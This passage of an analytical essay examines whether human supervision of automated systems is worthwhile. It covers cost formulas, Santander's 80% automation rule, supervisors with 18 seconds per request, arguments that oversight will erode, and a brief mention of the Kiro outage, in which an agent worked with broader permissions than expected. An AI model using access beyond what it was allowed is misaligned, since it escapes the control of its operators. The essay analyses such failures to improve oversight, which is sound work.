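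But supervision has to be fast. Knight lost nearly $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million, but if a supervisor had needed 20 minutes to understand the problem, the loss would have reached nearly $200 million. The formula fits such cases poorly because supervision in it prevents harm altogether, while a late stop only reduces the harm.

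Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to a lender that makes 1,000 decisions a month, 3% of which are wrong. Human review costs $100,000 a month and cuts the share of errors that cause harm from 85% to 15%, preventing 21 harmful errors a month. For a factory whose repair agent had the same error rates, review would be worthwhile if a harmful error cost more than about $4,800. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors, as in the complacency experiment described earlier, review would prevent about five harmful errors a month and the threshold would rise to about $18,500.

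All these probabilities are assumptions, and Srivastava and Sah leave validating them to future work. They estimate that validation would take more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, plus data on how many systems ran without an incident. A single factory could get a useful estimate more easily by planting known faults in a test and counting how many get past the supervisor. If 15 of 100 did, the true rate would probably be between 9% and 23%.

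The formula also assumes that automation does not change the failure rate and that harm occurs only after a failure. Srivastava and Sah admit that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight. The second assumption is doubtful too, because a supervisor can cause harm by overriding a machine that was right.

### The 80% rule

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the Spanish bank Santander's AI Lab, proposes tests for companies to apply before they automate a job. The first test is whether automation brings a net benefit of at least 15%. The next four score the risks of losing knowledge that people cannot fully write down, losing resilience, breaking future rules and losing trust. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and any score of 0.70 or more rules out full automation. A final check on the weighted average catches jobs with several moderate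 risks.

In one example, a company should keep people to triage production incidents because the job scores 0.82 for lost resilience. The job has no manual fallback, five automated systems depend on it, and the company can tolerate only an hour of downtime.

The 80% rule addresses a different problem, which is that many individually safe decisions can add up to a process nobody can run by hand. It uses the automated share of working time:

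automated share = minutes of fully automated tasks / minutes of all tasks

The rule gives a warning if the share is at least 80% and no step includes a person required by regulation. Suppose a repair consists of a 60-minute diagnosis, a 30-minute replacement and a 10-minute final check. If the company automates the first two, the share is 90 / 100 = 90%, and the rule gives a warning. The table shows how easily the warning disappears.

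| Version of the repair process | Automated share | Warning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person does the final check by company choice | 90% | Yes |
| The law requires a person for the final check | 90% | No |
| The company adds a 15-minute manual sign-off | 78% | No |
| The automated tasks now take a tenth of the time | 47% | No |
| AI does every task, with a person supervising each one | 0% | No |

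Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that a legally required person gives the process a defensible recovery point. The law does make it harder for a company to remove that person later. But the person doing the check has the same 10 minutes, the same tools and the same fading diagnostic knowledge in the first two rows of the table.

The fourth row depends on whether the company measures task times before or after automation, which the formula doesn't specify. The last row follows from counting only fully automated tasks, so a task that AI does under supervision doesn't add to the share.

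Working time is also a poor measure of importance. If the company automated only a 10-minute safety check, the share would be 10%, even if that check was the most important step. By contrast, almost every lights-out factory would get a warning, whether or not it could recover from faults, because nearly all its working time is automated and European machinery law rarely requires a person at any step.

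One of the resilience scores seems to be backwards, so a company that applied it literally would be more willing to automate the jobs of people who notice new problems. For example, a technician's job might have no manual fallback, one hour of tolerable downtime, three dependent systems and 20% of cases passed to somebody else. If the technician can spot new kinds of threat, the job scores 0.56, which passes the resilience test for automation. If the technician cannot, it scores 0.73, and the company should keep the technician.

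Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by consensus within their lab, for financial services only. They are checking the method against past automation decisions but have no results yet, and they have not tested whether two assessors would give the same job the same scores. They show that the 0.70 threshold could be raised by at least 14% without changing the three example decisions to keep people involved, but this doesn't establish that 0.70 is the right threshold.

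The method is still useful as a list of questions because an ordinary cost calculation would probably leave out manual fallback and lost knowledge. The 80% figure should prompt a closer look rather than serve as a pass mark.

### Whether a required supervisor can do anything useful

Neither proposal includes a direct test of whether the supervisor has enough time. Suppose one person supervises 100 robots that each request approval twice an hour, which leaves 18 seconds per request. If a proper review takes two minutes, the factory needs about seven supervisors, but with only one it could still claim that a person approves every action.

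Some economic pressures favour even less supervision. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that owners delegate decisions to managers because managers can respond to events that nobody planned for. A manager is worth less when a machine can calculate the right response. Fagan thinks owners could also give machines the job of monitoring from a distance, which might otherwise stay with people. He expects automation without any human oversight to become efficient and common in some fields.

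Supervision could erode like this even if people remained just as good at it. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 99% of 10,000 faults a year, and a person who costs $200,000 a year catches 80 of the 100 it misses, at $2,500 each. If the monitor improves to 99.9%, it misses ten faults and the person catches eight of them, at $25,000 each. Complacency would probably mean the person catches fewer than eight.

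This argument is strong for routine faults that are cheap to fix. Fagan's main example is an automated newsletter, where a mistake does little damage. The argument is weaker for a chemical plant, where catching one of the last ten faults could be worth far more than $25,000. A monitor may also rely on the same faulty sensor or wrong assumption as the machine it checks. Fagan accepts that no company today eliminates managers' discretion, because circumstances change unpredictably.

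Another objection is that a required supervisor may be there mainly to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it, and create an illusion of control. The supervisor with 18 seconds per request is in this position. After an accident, the factory could produce a record that a named person approved the fatal action.

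Blaming a person is fair if they had the information, time and authority to choose differently. If Amazon's account of the Kiro outage is right, an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and people could have corrected that before the agent started work. If the person lacked any of these, responsibility belongs with whoever decided how many robots one person should supervise.

The blame problem is therefore an argument only against nominal supervision. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A regulator could apply the same standard by requiring factories to plant test faults and report how many their supervisors stop in time. If the supervisors stopped only a few, the factory would have to give them more time, improve the alarms or add automatic protection, so hiring someone just to approve the system's decisions would not meet the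 requirement.

People may also be more useful away from the live process. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. An engineer who reviews a month of automated repairs, with hours to think instead of 18 seconds, might notice that the same pump has failed four times after the same diagnosis. The work would also preserve some diagnostic skill. Such a review comes too late to stop the first bad repair, so the factory would still need automatic limits on how much its machines can change before a person reviews the changes.
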